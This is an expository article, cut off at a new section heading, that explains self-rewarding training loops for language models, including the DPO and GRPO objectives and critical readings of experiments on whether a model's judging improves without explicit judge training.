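# Emergent versus explicitly trained judging in language models that learn from their own judgements

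## How a language model can be trained on its own judgements

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. Its developers then train it further to answer requests usefully and refuse harmful ones. This training requires a signal of which answers are good. For years that signal came mostly from people, but newer methods get it from the model being trained. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, learns from the scores, and repeats the process with its updated weights. Developers must choose whether to rely on the model's existing ability to score answers or to train that ability explicitly, alongside answering.

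The model is both the *generator*, which writes answers, and the *judge*, which scores or compares them. The generator is often called the "policy" in the literature.

### From a fixed reward model to a self-judging loop

The standard method with human raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a number, called a reward, that is higher for the answers people preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to relate rewards to choices, the Bradley-Terry model. It puts the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 at σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 0.5. Once the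 reward model fits the raters' choices, the developers freeze its weights, which makes it a *frozen judge*, and use reinforcement learning to train the language model, or generator, to produce answers that earn high rewards.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that a frozen reward model cannot improve alongside the language model, and that its quality is limited by the human data used to train it. Their system, the first full example of the self-judging loop, has the language model score its own answers instead of using a separate reward model.

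The model is given a prompt with the question, the answer and an explanation of what to look for, and it writes its verdict as ordinary text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named this practice LLM-as-a-judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The judge can compare two answers, grade one on its own, or grade one against a reference solution. Yuan and colleagues graded answers one at a time, with a prompt that lists five criteria worth a point each and asks for a short justification and a total. The prompt's wording matters a good deal. When they tried another five-point prompt on the same model, the share of answer pairs it ranked in the same order as humans fell from 65.1% to 26.6%. This is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, presumably because many answers received equal scores.

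Each round of the loop starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the current *checkpoint* (the model's weights as saved at that point) samples four different answers. The same checkpoint scores every answer three times, and the system averages the scores because they vary between attempts. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a *preference pair*, labelled better and worse respectively. If their scores are equal, the system discards the pair. Training on the pairs produces the next checkpoint, which writes and scores the answers for the following round.

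A model that judges its own answers may favour them. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 about 25%, though they had too little data to establish a general bias. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) advises against using a model to evaluate its own answers for this reason. Self-preference is less of a problem inside the training loop, because all four candidates come from the same model and a uniform preference for its own text cancels out of the comparison. However, a judge that prefers longer answers will still label them as winners, and the generator will learn to write them. When Zheng and colleagues padded answers by restating their numbered lists, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

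### The DPO loss and the implicit reward

The training step in this loop uses *direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair, its loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the winning answer and *y_l* the losing one. The term π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer *y*, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word-pieces a model reads and writes). The term π_ref is the same probability under a reference model, normally a fixed copy of the checkpoint where training began. The ratio ρ(*y*) is therefore the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer.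 The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the reference.

The loss has the same shape as the one for fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model, −log σ(r_w − r_l). Matching the terms shows what plays the part of the reward:

$$
\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

An answer's *implicit reward* is high if training has made the answer much more likely than it was under the reference model.

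The match is more than a resemblance. RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward *r* minus β times its divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of that problem, in which each answer's reference probability gets multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then divided by a constant *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

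$$
r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)
$$

where π_r is the best model for the reward *r*. *Z*(*x*) would be very expensive to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, so it disappears when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference, the loss can do without it.

A model in the self-judging loop therefore contains two judges: the prompted judge, which writes out a score, and the implicit reward, which is computed from the probabilities of an answer under two checkpoints. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) treats them as competing reward models inside one network. DPO directly trains the implicit reward to agree with the labels, but it does not train the prompted judge to agree with anything.

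### One round, worked through

Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" and the model writes four answers, A to D. The judge scores each answer three times, and the averages are 2.7 for A, 3.3 for B, 4.0 for C and 4.7 for D. D becomes the winner and A the loser, and B and C are discarded.

When training starts, the model and its reference copy are identical, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. The gradient raises the probability of D's tokens and lowers that of A's. If, after some steps, the log-probability of D has risen by 3 and that of A has fallen by 5, then with β at 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.5. The gap between them is 0.8, and the loss has fallen to 0.37. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the implicit reward already orders correctly by a wide margin.

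The judge wrote twelve short evaluations, each with a justification and a score. The training data includes neither the text of these evaluations nor the judging prompt. The scores were used only to choose the two answers in the pair and their order. The size of the two-point gap between D and A doesn't affect the loss, which would have been the same if these two answers had scored 4.7 and 4.3.

The model's judging may still change, because the same weights that were updated to favour D over A will score the answers in the next round. *Emergent judging* means judging skill that changes in this way, for better or worse, during a loop in which no training signal acts on judgements. Yuan and colleagues expected it to improve, reasoning that scoring an answer is an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions in general should also get better at scoring. Zhou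 and colleagues give the lack of supervision on judgements as a reason why it might not. *Explicit judge training* supplies that supervision by rewarding, ranking or imitating the judgements themselves.

### Scores within a group

DPO discards the middle answers, but reinforcement learning can use every answer. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and each answer receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from the score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's *advantage*. A positive advantage makes every token of that answer likelier, and a negative one makes them less likely. A cap limits the size of each update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model. For the bread answers, the advantages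 are about −1.30, −0.50, 0.43 and 1.37, so training makes C slightly likelier and B slightly less likely. Because GRPO compares answers with their own group, developers don't need the second large network that older methods train to estimate the expected score. Here too, the training leaves out the judge's tokens unless the designers also sample a group of judgements and reward the good ones.

### Three design questions

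Systems in this field differ in whether the judge shares its weights with the generator, whether the judge's weights change during the loop, and whether any training signal in the loop acts on its judgements. The judge's weights must change if its judgements are trained, or if it shares weights with a generator that changes, so only five of the eight combinations are possible.

| Arrangement | Shares weights with the generator | Weights change during the loop | Training signal on judgements |
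|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to human preferences, then fixed | No | No | No |
| Separate judge, replaced now and then by a recent copy of the generator | No | Yes | No |
| Separate reward model, retrained as the generator changes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One model that scores its own answers and trains only on answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| One model that trains on both answers and judgements | Yes | Yes | Yes |

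A judge that starts as a copy of the generator but then stays fixed belongs in the top row. Every other row has a *moving judge*, one that changes during training. *DeepSeekMath* tried a moving judge that is separate from the generator. Its iterative variant keeps retraining the reward model on fresh answers from the generator, with a tenth of the older data mixed in, because an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise a generator that has since changed.

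Many systems that count as emergent are mixed cases that don't fit the table neatly, because the model is trained on examples of judging, called *seed judge data*, before the loop begins. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,630 such examples before the first round. To make them, they had an earlier version of the model write evaluations and kept those whose scores ranked the answers as human raters had. Zhou and colleagues added 2,000 judging examples at the same stage. The loop itself doesn't explicitly train judging, but a later gain could depend on this earlier training. Yuan and colleagues regard the seed data as helpful but not strictly necessary.

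### Measuring a judge

Whether judging improves in a loop depends on how one measures it, and the common measures can disagree.

Most studies compare the judge's rankings with people's by counting how often both put a pair of answers in the same order. A stricter test is whether the judge reproduces the whole human ranking. On MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When both were included, with the changed verdicts counted as ties, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% between experts.

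How well a judge agrees with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so they were not rating at random. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that pooling raters who disagree can make a judge seem to match or surpass humans.

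Human labels are slow and costly, so experimenters often use a stronger model's verdicts instead, but the two models may share blind spots. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had five models and three human raters assess answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. On linguistic acceptability, the models agreed with one another as well as the humans did (a correlation of 0.36 in both cases), but the models' correlation with the humans was only 0.21. The gap was much smaller on the one criterion that raters could check. A self-trained judge that comes to agree more with a stronger model may therefore have learned only that model's preferences, especially on matters of style.

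For questions with known answers, one can check whether the judge picks the correct one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on hard questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, and kept questions on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, similar in style because the same model wrote both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose correctly in 64.3% of these pairs, and in 44.8% of pairs built the same way from its own answers. The pairs from its own answers are hard for it by construction, but they are close to what a model judges when it scores its own answers in training. Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning, has since scored 94.7% on the benchmark, according to Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*.

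Subramanian's results also show that two judges can agree with humans about equally often but score very differently on JudgeBench. The small model Qwen3.5-4B agreed with human preferences on 81.5% of MT-bench pairs, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 on 83.1%, but on JudgeBench they scored 65.6% and 84.4%. Tan and colleagues offer a likely reason: on hard questions, human raters tend to favour answers that look plausible or are longer, so a judge can match them without being able to tell which answer is correct.

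Known answers also make it possible to compare how well a model judges with how well it solves. Tan and colleagues found the two close together, with GPT-4o solving 54.6% of the JudgeBench questions and judging 56.6% of the pairs correctly. If judging follows solving, training a model on answers should improve its judging without further effort, which would support the case for emergent judging. But the two abilities are only loosely linked. Every model tested was worse at judging coding answers than at writing them, and Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded answers to elementary mathematics problems that it could solve when asked separately. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had worked out beforehand, which shows that it had failed to use an ability it already had.

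A judge that scores well on a benchmark can still be a poor source of reward for training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models and found that their benchmark accuracy correlated at 0.87 with how well they picked the best of 16 answers. Benchmark accuracy was a much weaker predictor of results in reinforcement learning. In 17 training runs, reward models built on a different base model from the generator's often failed to improve the generator, even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. A model that judges its own answers avoids this mismatch, which is a reason to use the same weights for judging and generating, but the paper tested only separate reward models.

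## Self-Rewarding Language Models: judging improves without further judge training

The main evidence for emergent judging comes from the experiment that introduced the self-judging loop. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to judge before the loop began, then trained it only on answers. Its judging kept improving during the loop, though most of the measured gain in accuracy came from the initial judge training.

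### From seed data to the third model

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), from Meta, described a forerunner of this loop. A language model wrote an instruction for each of about 502,000 passages of web text, rated out of five how well the passage answered it, and was trained on the best-rated pairs. The improved model then rated all the pairs again, so the judge changed between rounds. People had written the answers it judged, whereas Yuan and colleagues had the model write the answers as well.

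The researchers began with Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on two sets of examples built from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people wrote and ranked the answers. One set contained 3,200 prompts, each with the answer that people had ranked highest. The other contained the 1,630 examples of seed judge data. A model fine-tuned on the 3,200 instruction examples had written these evaluations, and the researchers had filtered them using the human rankings. They had also discarded some of the many evaluations with a score of 4 to make the scores less skewed. They set aside another 541 examples to test the judge.

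M1 is the model fine-tuned on both sets. It wrote and scored its own answers to new prompts, which yielded 3,964 preference pairs, and DPO on those pairs produced M2. M2 wrote and scored answers in the same way, and training on the resulting 6,942 pairs produced M3. Training after M1 used no examples of judging.

The model's improvement depended on learning from losing answers as well as winning ones. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned on good answers alone, as Li and colleagues had done, they added 11,254 answers that the model had scored 5 out of 5. The resulting model did no better than a baseline trained only on the instruction examples, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

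The loop also used two outside models. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on more than a million human annotations, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2 compared checkpoints every 200 training steps to help decide when to stop training, and therefore which versions of M2 and M3 to keep. No outside model labelled the preference pairs.

The models' answers improved a great deal. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's, the win rate rose from 9.9% for M1 to 15.4% for M2 and 20.4% for M3. In direct comparisons, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of prompts and lost on 11.7%.

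### How much the judge improved

To test the judge, Yuan and colleagues compared its scores with human rankings of the held-out Open Assistant answers. The baseline for this comparison was trained on the 3,200 instruction examples but not on any examples of judging.

| Measure of agreement with people | Baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers in the same order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
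| Whole ranking reproduced exactly | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

The seed judge data added 13.6 points of pairwise accuracy, and the two rounds of the loop added 3.0. By this measure, explicit training accounts for more than four-fifths of the improvement. In the second round, exact matches stopped increasing and the judge became slightly worse at picking the best answer.

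The two rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, show the reverse, with most of the improvement being emergent. Spearman's correlation rose by 0.026 with the seed data and by 0.070 in the loop, and Kendall's rose by 0.020 and 0.071 respectively.

The figures do not fit together in any obvious way, so it is hard to know which to believe. In its simplest form, Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs on which two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. If M1 agreed with people on 78.7% of pairs, it disagreed on at most 21.3%, and the correlation should be at least 0.57, but the reported value is 0.253. The researchers must have treated ties differently in the two calculations, or averaged over prompts in one and over pairs in the other, and the paper does not explain which. The comparison between 13.6 points and 3.0 is therefore less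 reliable than it looks.

The test was also small. People had ranked 2.85 answers per prompt on average, so if each of the 541 test examples is one answer, they cover about 190 prompts and a little over 500 pairs. A gain of 3 points is then about 15 pairs. At an accuracy near 80%, the standard error would be nearly 2 points if the pairs were independent, and it is probably larger because pairs from the same prompt are not. The rise in exact matches from M1 to M2 is about two prompts. All five measures were higher for M3 than for M1, which is somewhat reassuring, but they all come from the same scores on the same answers.

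### The argument from transfer

Yuan and colleagues expected the loop to improve judging because better instruction-following would carry over to the judging prompt. They did not expect the gain to come from examples of judging, since almost none of the loop's training data looked like a judging task. They compare this transfer to multitask training, in which a network that learns many tasks together often does better on each.

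If Yuan and colleagues are right, a developer can get a better judge without further judge training. Explicit judge training needs some way to tell good judgements from bad, which usually means human rankings, a stronger model or questions with known answers. It also adds a second task, which shares the model's weights with the first and may compete with it. An emergent judge needs neither this extra data nor the second task, and unlike a frozen reward model it changes along with the generator. Yuan and colleagues hoped that this would eventually let a model surpass the human data it started from, although they expected the improvement to level off in practice.

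The results in "Self-Rewarding Language Models" give the transfer hypothesis mixed support. With the judge examples added, M1 answered about as well as the baseline, winning 30.5% of comparisons and losing 30.9%. The researchers mapped the training texts by similarity and found the judge examples far from the instruction examples. They suggest this is one reason learning to judge did not harm answering. But if the two tasks are different enough that learning to judge does not affect answering, it is less clear why training on answers should improve judging. Transfer may work in only one direction, but the experiment does not explain why it would.

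Comparisons between models look more favourable. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by GPT-4o's assessment of their answers, and again by how often their judgements of other answers matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of more technical prompts. These figures exclude the half or more of comparisons in which GPT-4o's preference changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Including them lowered the correlations to 0.74 and 0.79.

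Both rankings used GPT-4o as the standard, so a model whose preferences happened to match GPT-4o's would have done well in both. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoids this problem by using tasks with known answers, and still reports correlations between solving and judging of 0.80 on mathematics problems, 0.71 on general knowledge and 0.90 on coding.

Neither result shows that improving a model's answers improves its judging. Larger models with better pretraining tend to do both well, so the two skills can be correlated even if neither improves the other. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the correlation holds during training, and say that self-improvement would be feasible if it did. They also warn that fine-tuning a model as a judge could raise its score on their judging benchmark without making its answers much better.

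On individual questions, a model that knew the answer was only somewhat more likely to judge another model's answer correctly. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, recorded whether a model could solve a question and whether it correctly marked another model's answer to the same question. They controlled for whether that answer was right, because the judges strongly tended to mark answers as correct, which makes a judge look accurate on right answers whatever it knows. Across 11 models and three datasets, 25 of the 33 correlations between solving and judging were below 0.3 and none reached 0.5.

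Lin and colleagues also tested a simple remedy in the same study. When they put the judge's own solution into the judging prompt as a reference, 22 of the 33 correlations rose above 0.5. As with GPT-4's misgrading of mathematics, the judges had not been using information that they could generate themselves. However, a judge given its own wrong solution may reject a correct answer. On one broad set of multiple-choice questions, the reference helped only models that could solve more than about half of the questions.

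If judging generally works this way, getting better at answering will improve a model's judging only to the extent that the model uses what it has learned when it judges. The transfer argument depends on the model doing this without being instructed to.

A theoretical paper with a promising title turns out to concern a different judge. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that a self-rewarding loop can recover from a poor start, because the influence of the initial model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Their model never writes a judgement. Its reward for an answer is the log-probability that it already assigns to that answer:

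$$
r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)
$$

where π_t is the model at round *t*. With this reward, the known solution of the RLHF objective becomes

$$
\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}
$$

With β = 1, if a model gives the two possible answers to a question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, an ideal round of training changes these to 0.69 and 0.31, and a second round to 0.84 and 0.16. The model grows more confident in its favourite whether or not that answer is right. The proof centres on a measure of this confidence, the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely answer. Fu and colleagues therefore explain why such a loop becomes more consistent with itself, but not whether a prompted judge gets better at ranking answers.

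### Removing the seed judge data

Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop from the baseline model without the seed judge data, which is a cleaner test of emergent judging. The resulting models improved on the baseline in both rounds but fell far behind the main run, and the gap widened in the second round.

The judge limited the number of training pairs. It did not always give a score in the required format, and when it did, the scores tended to converge on 4. Equal scores yield no pair, so most prompts produced no training data. From the same number of prompts, the first round yielded 541 pairs and the second 429, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main run.

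Yuan and colleagues take this as evidence that the seed data helps the loop, and it clearly does, but the comparison mixes two effects. The models without seed data learned from a worse judge and from fewer pairs, a seventh as many in the first round and a sixteenth as many in the second. Training on a random sample of the trained judge's pairs, 541 in the first round and 429 in the second, would have separated the effect of label quality from the effect of quantity. Without that run, we can't tell whether the seed data taught the model which answers are better or mainly taught it to use the whole scale. The researchers had removed some of the 4s from that data, which made it well suited to teaching the model to use the whole scale.

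The paper also gives only win rates for this ablation. It doesn't report whether the unseeded judge agreed with people more often after each round, which would be the most direct test of emergent judging. In the main run, the later gains may have depended on the seed data.

### How much of the skill is in the prompt

The same difficulty is more pronounced in the prompt test. Switching to a prompt from Li and colleagues cut the baseline model's pairwise accuracy from 65.1% to 26.6%, with no change in training. That 38.5-point drop is almost three times the gain from the seed judge data and about thirteen times the gain from the loop.

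Li and colleagues' prompt describes five grades of answer and has the model choose one. Yuan and colleagues think this was harder than using the additive prompt, which lets the model award one point at a time, because the model could not easily break the choice into smaller questions. Ties probably explain some of the low accuracy, but not all of it, because the judge also tended slightly to put answers in the wrong order (its Spearman correlation with people was −0.18).

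*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) offers some outside support. It used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 web pages for educational value, tried several prompt formats, and found that the additive scale worked best. It gives no figures for the alternatives, and rating web pages is a different task, but the result shows that the scale's advantage was not limited to Llama 2.

Some of what these experiments measure as judging skill is therefore elicitation, meaning how well prompting or training gets a model to use an ability it already has. The seed data may work partly this way, since the baseline model wrote those evaluations itself and people's rankings only filtered them. The emergent gain may also be elicitation, because a model that follows instructions better will apply a scoring rubric more faithfully, which is close to what Yuan and colleagues propose. If so, the improvement has a limit.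 Once a model applies the rubric faithfully, it would need a better rubric or more knowledge of which answers are good to improve further.

The rubric could be improved. None of its five points is for correctness, and the fourth and fifth both require an answer that reads as if an AI assistant wrote it. That requirement made sense for Li and colleagues, whose candidates were passages from the web, but all the candidates in the self-judging loop come from a model trained as an assistant. The requirement can hardly separate them, which may be one reason scores bunched at 4.

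### Length, mathematics and a missing comparison

Answers grew longer with every round, averaging 1,092 characters for M1, 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3. The human-written seed answers averaged 1,072. The AlpacaEval win rates were not corrected for length, so an unknown part of the rise from 9.9% to 20.4% may be due to longer answers. A blind human evaluation also favoured the later models, but it covered 50 prompts and the paper's authors did the rating.

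Length could affect the judging results too. If people tended to rank longer Open Assistant answers higher, a judge that increasingly favoured longer answers would agree with them more often without getting better at recognising quality. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the growth in length as an open problem, but do not report whether the judge's preference for length changed.

The gains in mathematics were small. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the score for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 between M1 and M3, and the score for other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the Open Assistant prompts, which include little reasoning. They conclude that the loop mostly helps a model better use knowledge it already has.

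These results all come from one model and one sequence of three checkpoints, only two of which the loop produced. When *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) re-ran the method on a smaller model as a baseline, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose on one test and fell on another.

The experiment also doesn't test whether the judge's improvement mattered. That would take another run, with M1 as a frozen judge scoring M2's answers in the second round. If the resulting model were as good as M3, M2's extra 1.7 points of judging accuracy would have made no difference, and the gains in answering would be due to the seed judge data alone.

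### Judging one step at a time

In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to improve results in mathematics by keeping the loop but changing what the model judges. The model compares two candidates for the next step of a solution instead of scoring a finished solution. They had found that GPT-4o agreed with people at a rate of 0.88 when it compared steps and 0.32 when it scored whole solutions. These figures are not strictly comparable, because agreeing on one of two options is easier than agreeing on a score, but the size of the gap suggests that the form of the question matters here as well.

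No existing dataset paired step comparisons with written judgements, so the researchers made one. They trained a separate model on PRM800K, a dataset of solution steps marked right or wrong, and used it to pick the best and worst candidates for each step in a search through possible solutions. OpenAI's o1 then compared each pair and explained its choice. The researchers kept a judgement only if o1's verdict matched the separate model's and stayed the same when the two steps swapped places. This gave about 4,200 judge examples for training and 500 for testing. The model's later rounds used only its own verdicts, but its initial judge training relied on stronger supervision than Yuan and colleagues had used.

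After fine-tuning on these examples and on about 29,000 worked solutions, the model enters the loop. At each point in a solution, it writes six candidates for the next step and compares them with one another. A candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best and worst candidates form a preference pair, and the solution continues from the best. If the top and bottom scores are equal, the model discards the previous step and tries again. DPO then trains the model on the pairs, with the problem and the earlier steps as the prompt. Each round used new problems, from 400 in the first to 1,200 in the third.

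Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math, a model already specialised in mathematics. The table lists each checkpoint's accuracy at judging steps alongside its average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Checkpoint | 7B: judging | 7B: solving | 72B: judging | 72B: solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 57.2% | 36.1% | 73.4% | 48.6% |
| After seed training | 92.8% | 51.3% | 95.6% | 55.9% |
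| After round 1 | 91.6% | 53.8% | 95.8% | 59.4% |
| After round 2 | 92.0% | 54.2% | 95.2% | 59.3% |
| After round 3 | 92.2% | 55.7% | 95.6% | 60.6% |

Seed training raised judging accuracy by 35.6 points in the smaller model and 22.2 in the larger. Over the next three rounds, accuracy fell by 0.6 points in the smaller model and ended where it had started in the larger. The difference between explicit and emergent gains is far larger than in Yuan and colleagues' results.

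The changes in the later figures are too small to support Zhang and colleagues' interpretation that the model's judging gets slightly worse while it trains on mathematics, then recovers because its growing mathematical ability helps it judge. With 500 test pairs, 0.2 points is a single pair, so the 7B model's recovery from 91.6% to 92.2% is a difference of three pairs.

Solving did improve, and by more than in a self-rewarding loop that scored whole solutions. Over the same three rounds, the whole-solution loop raised the 7B model from 51.9% to 53.1% and lowered the 72B model from 57.1% to 55.8%. Much of the difference between the two loops comes from two competition sets of 30 and 40 problems, on which one more correct answer adds about 3 points. On the much larger MATH set, the step-by-step loop raised the 7B model from 69.5% to 73.3% and the 72B model from 75.6% to 76.6%.

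The generator improved for three rounds while its judge did not. This counts against the transfer argument, at least in its simple form, because solving and judging should share much of the same knowledge in this subject. It also shows that a loop can make progress with a judge that does not improve, as long as the judge is good enough at the start.

However, the test may have been too easy to reveal an improvement. The 72B model already judged 478 of the 500 pairs correctly when the loop began. Those pairs were the best and worst steps from a search, and the researchers had discarded every pair on which o1 and the separate model disagreed, which would have removed many hard cases. Inside the loop, the judge compares six steps that the same model has just written, which are likely to be closer in quality.

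## SELF-JUDGE: training the judge first, then freezing it

The step-by-step mathematics loop kept improving even though its judge did not. SELF-JUDGE uses such a judge by design. One model learns both to answer and to judge, and a frozen copy of it then does all the judging. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) also compared training with a frozen judge to the same training with one that kept changing, which Yuan and colleagues had not done.

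### One model, two tasks

The method starts from a set of preference pairs, and each pair supplies two kinds of training example. In one, the model sees the prompt and learns to write the winning answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning. In the other, it sees the prompt with both answers, labelled A and B, and learns to name the better one with a single token. Each pair appears in both orders. If *C* is the judging prompt, a pair with winner *y_w* and loser *y_l* therefore contributes

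$$
x \to y_w, \qquad C(x, y_w, y_l) \to \mathrm{A}, \qquad C(x, y_l, y_w) \to \mathrm{B}
$$

Lee and colleagues call this judge-augmented supervised fine-tuning. They applied it to Llama-2-7B, using 43,835 pairs from HH-Helpful, a collection of dialogues in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. They added about 22,000 preferred replies from a later part of the collection, only as examples of answering.

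The next stage uses two copies of the fine-tuned model, one that continues to train as the generator and one that stays frozen. For each prompt, the generator writes two answers, the frozen copy picks the better one, and DPO updates the generator on the resulting pair. The frozen copy also serves as DPO's reference model, so the system holds two models in memory, whereas RLHF with a separate reward model holds three.

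A one-token verdict is cheap enough to allow judging during training. Yuan and colleagues' written evaluations take much longer, so their system labels a large batch of answers before each round. SELF-JUDGE only has to read the probabilities of "A" and "B" after the judging prompt. It does this once for each order of the answers and averages the results, because judges tend to favour one position:

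$$
s(y_a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\pi(\mathrm{A} \mid C(x, y_a, y_b)) + \pi(\mathrm{B} \mid C(x, y_b, y_a))\big]
$$

Suppose the judge gives answer D a probability of 0.80 when D comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The judge prefers whichever answer it reads first, but D averages 0.575 across the two orders and its rival averages 0.425, so D wins.

The same judge can improve answers after training. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge compares them in a knockout tournament. With 16 answers, this takes 15 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120.

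On the original AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of the older model text-davinci-003, the trained generator won 44.88% of the time, compared with 33.46% for RLHF with a separate reward model and 35.14% for DPO on the original human pairs. Much of the advantage came from judging fresh answers. When Lee and colleagues started from the same jointly trained model and varied only the source of the pairs, the win rate was 28.57% with the dataset's pairs, 32.03% with pairs the starting model had written in advance, and 44.88% with pairs from the current generator.

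### What joint training does to judging

To measure judging, Lee and colleagues counted how often each judge agreed with people on held-out HH-Helpful pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with people | AlpacaEval win rate as a generator, before the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 66.11% | – |
| Trained only to judge | 66.49% | – |
| Trained to judge and to write the winning answers | 68.32% | 5.78% |
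| The same, with the additional 22,000 answers | 67.84% | 20.26% |

Training the model to answer as well as judge raised its judging accuracy by 1.8 points, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence of transfer from answering to judging. This tests transfer more directly than comparing different models, since the judging examples stayed the same and only the answering examples changed. But the effect is small, and they report no repeated runs. On a test set of about 2,000 pairs, the standard error at this accuracy would be around one point.

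It is also unclear what transferred. The answers that helped were the winners of the same pairs the judge was training on, so imitating them taught the model the same human preferences a second time. The additional answers came from outside those pairs, and training on them more than tripled the model's win rate as a generator but slightly lowered its accuracy as a judge. If better answering generally produced better judging, that accuracy should have risen. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additional answers were too different from the rest, because a model already trained on human preferences had written them.

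Joint training appeared to help the larger model more. At 13 billion parameters, the judge scored 72.13% with joint training and 66.86% without it, a gain of 5.3 points. The corresponding gain at 7 billion is 1.7 points, since the joint models in this comparison all trained on the additional answers too. Lee and colleagues conclude that transfer increases with model size, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend. It is also unclear which model served as the baseline. They describe it as a judge without joint training, but its 7B score, 66.11%, is the one they report elsewhere for the separate reward model.

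None of these comparisons includes a model without judge training. They show that joint training is a reasonable way to make a judge, but not how much it improves on the judging skill Llama-2-7B would have without it.

### Principles, reasons and the cost to answering

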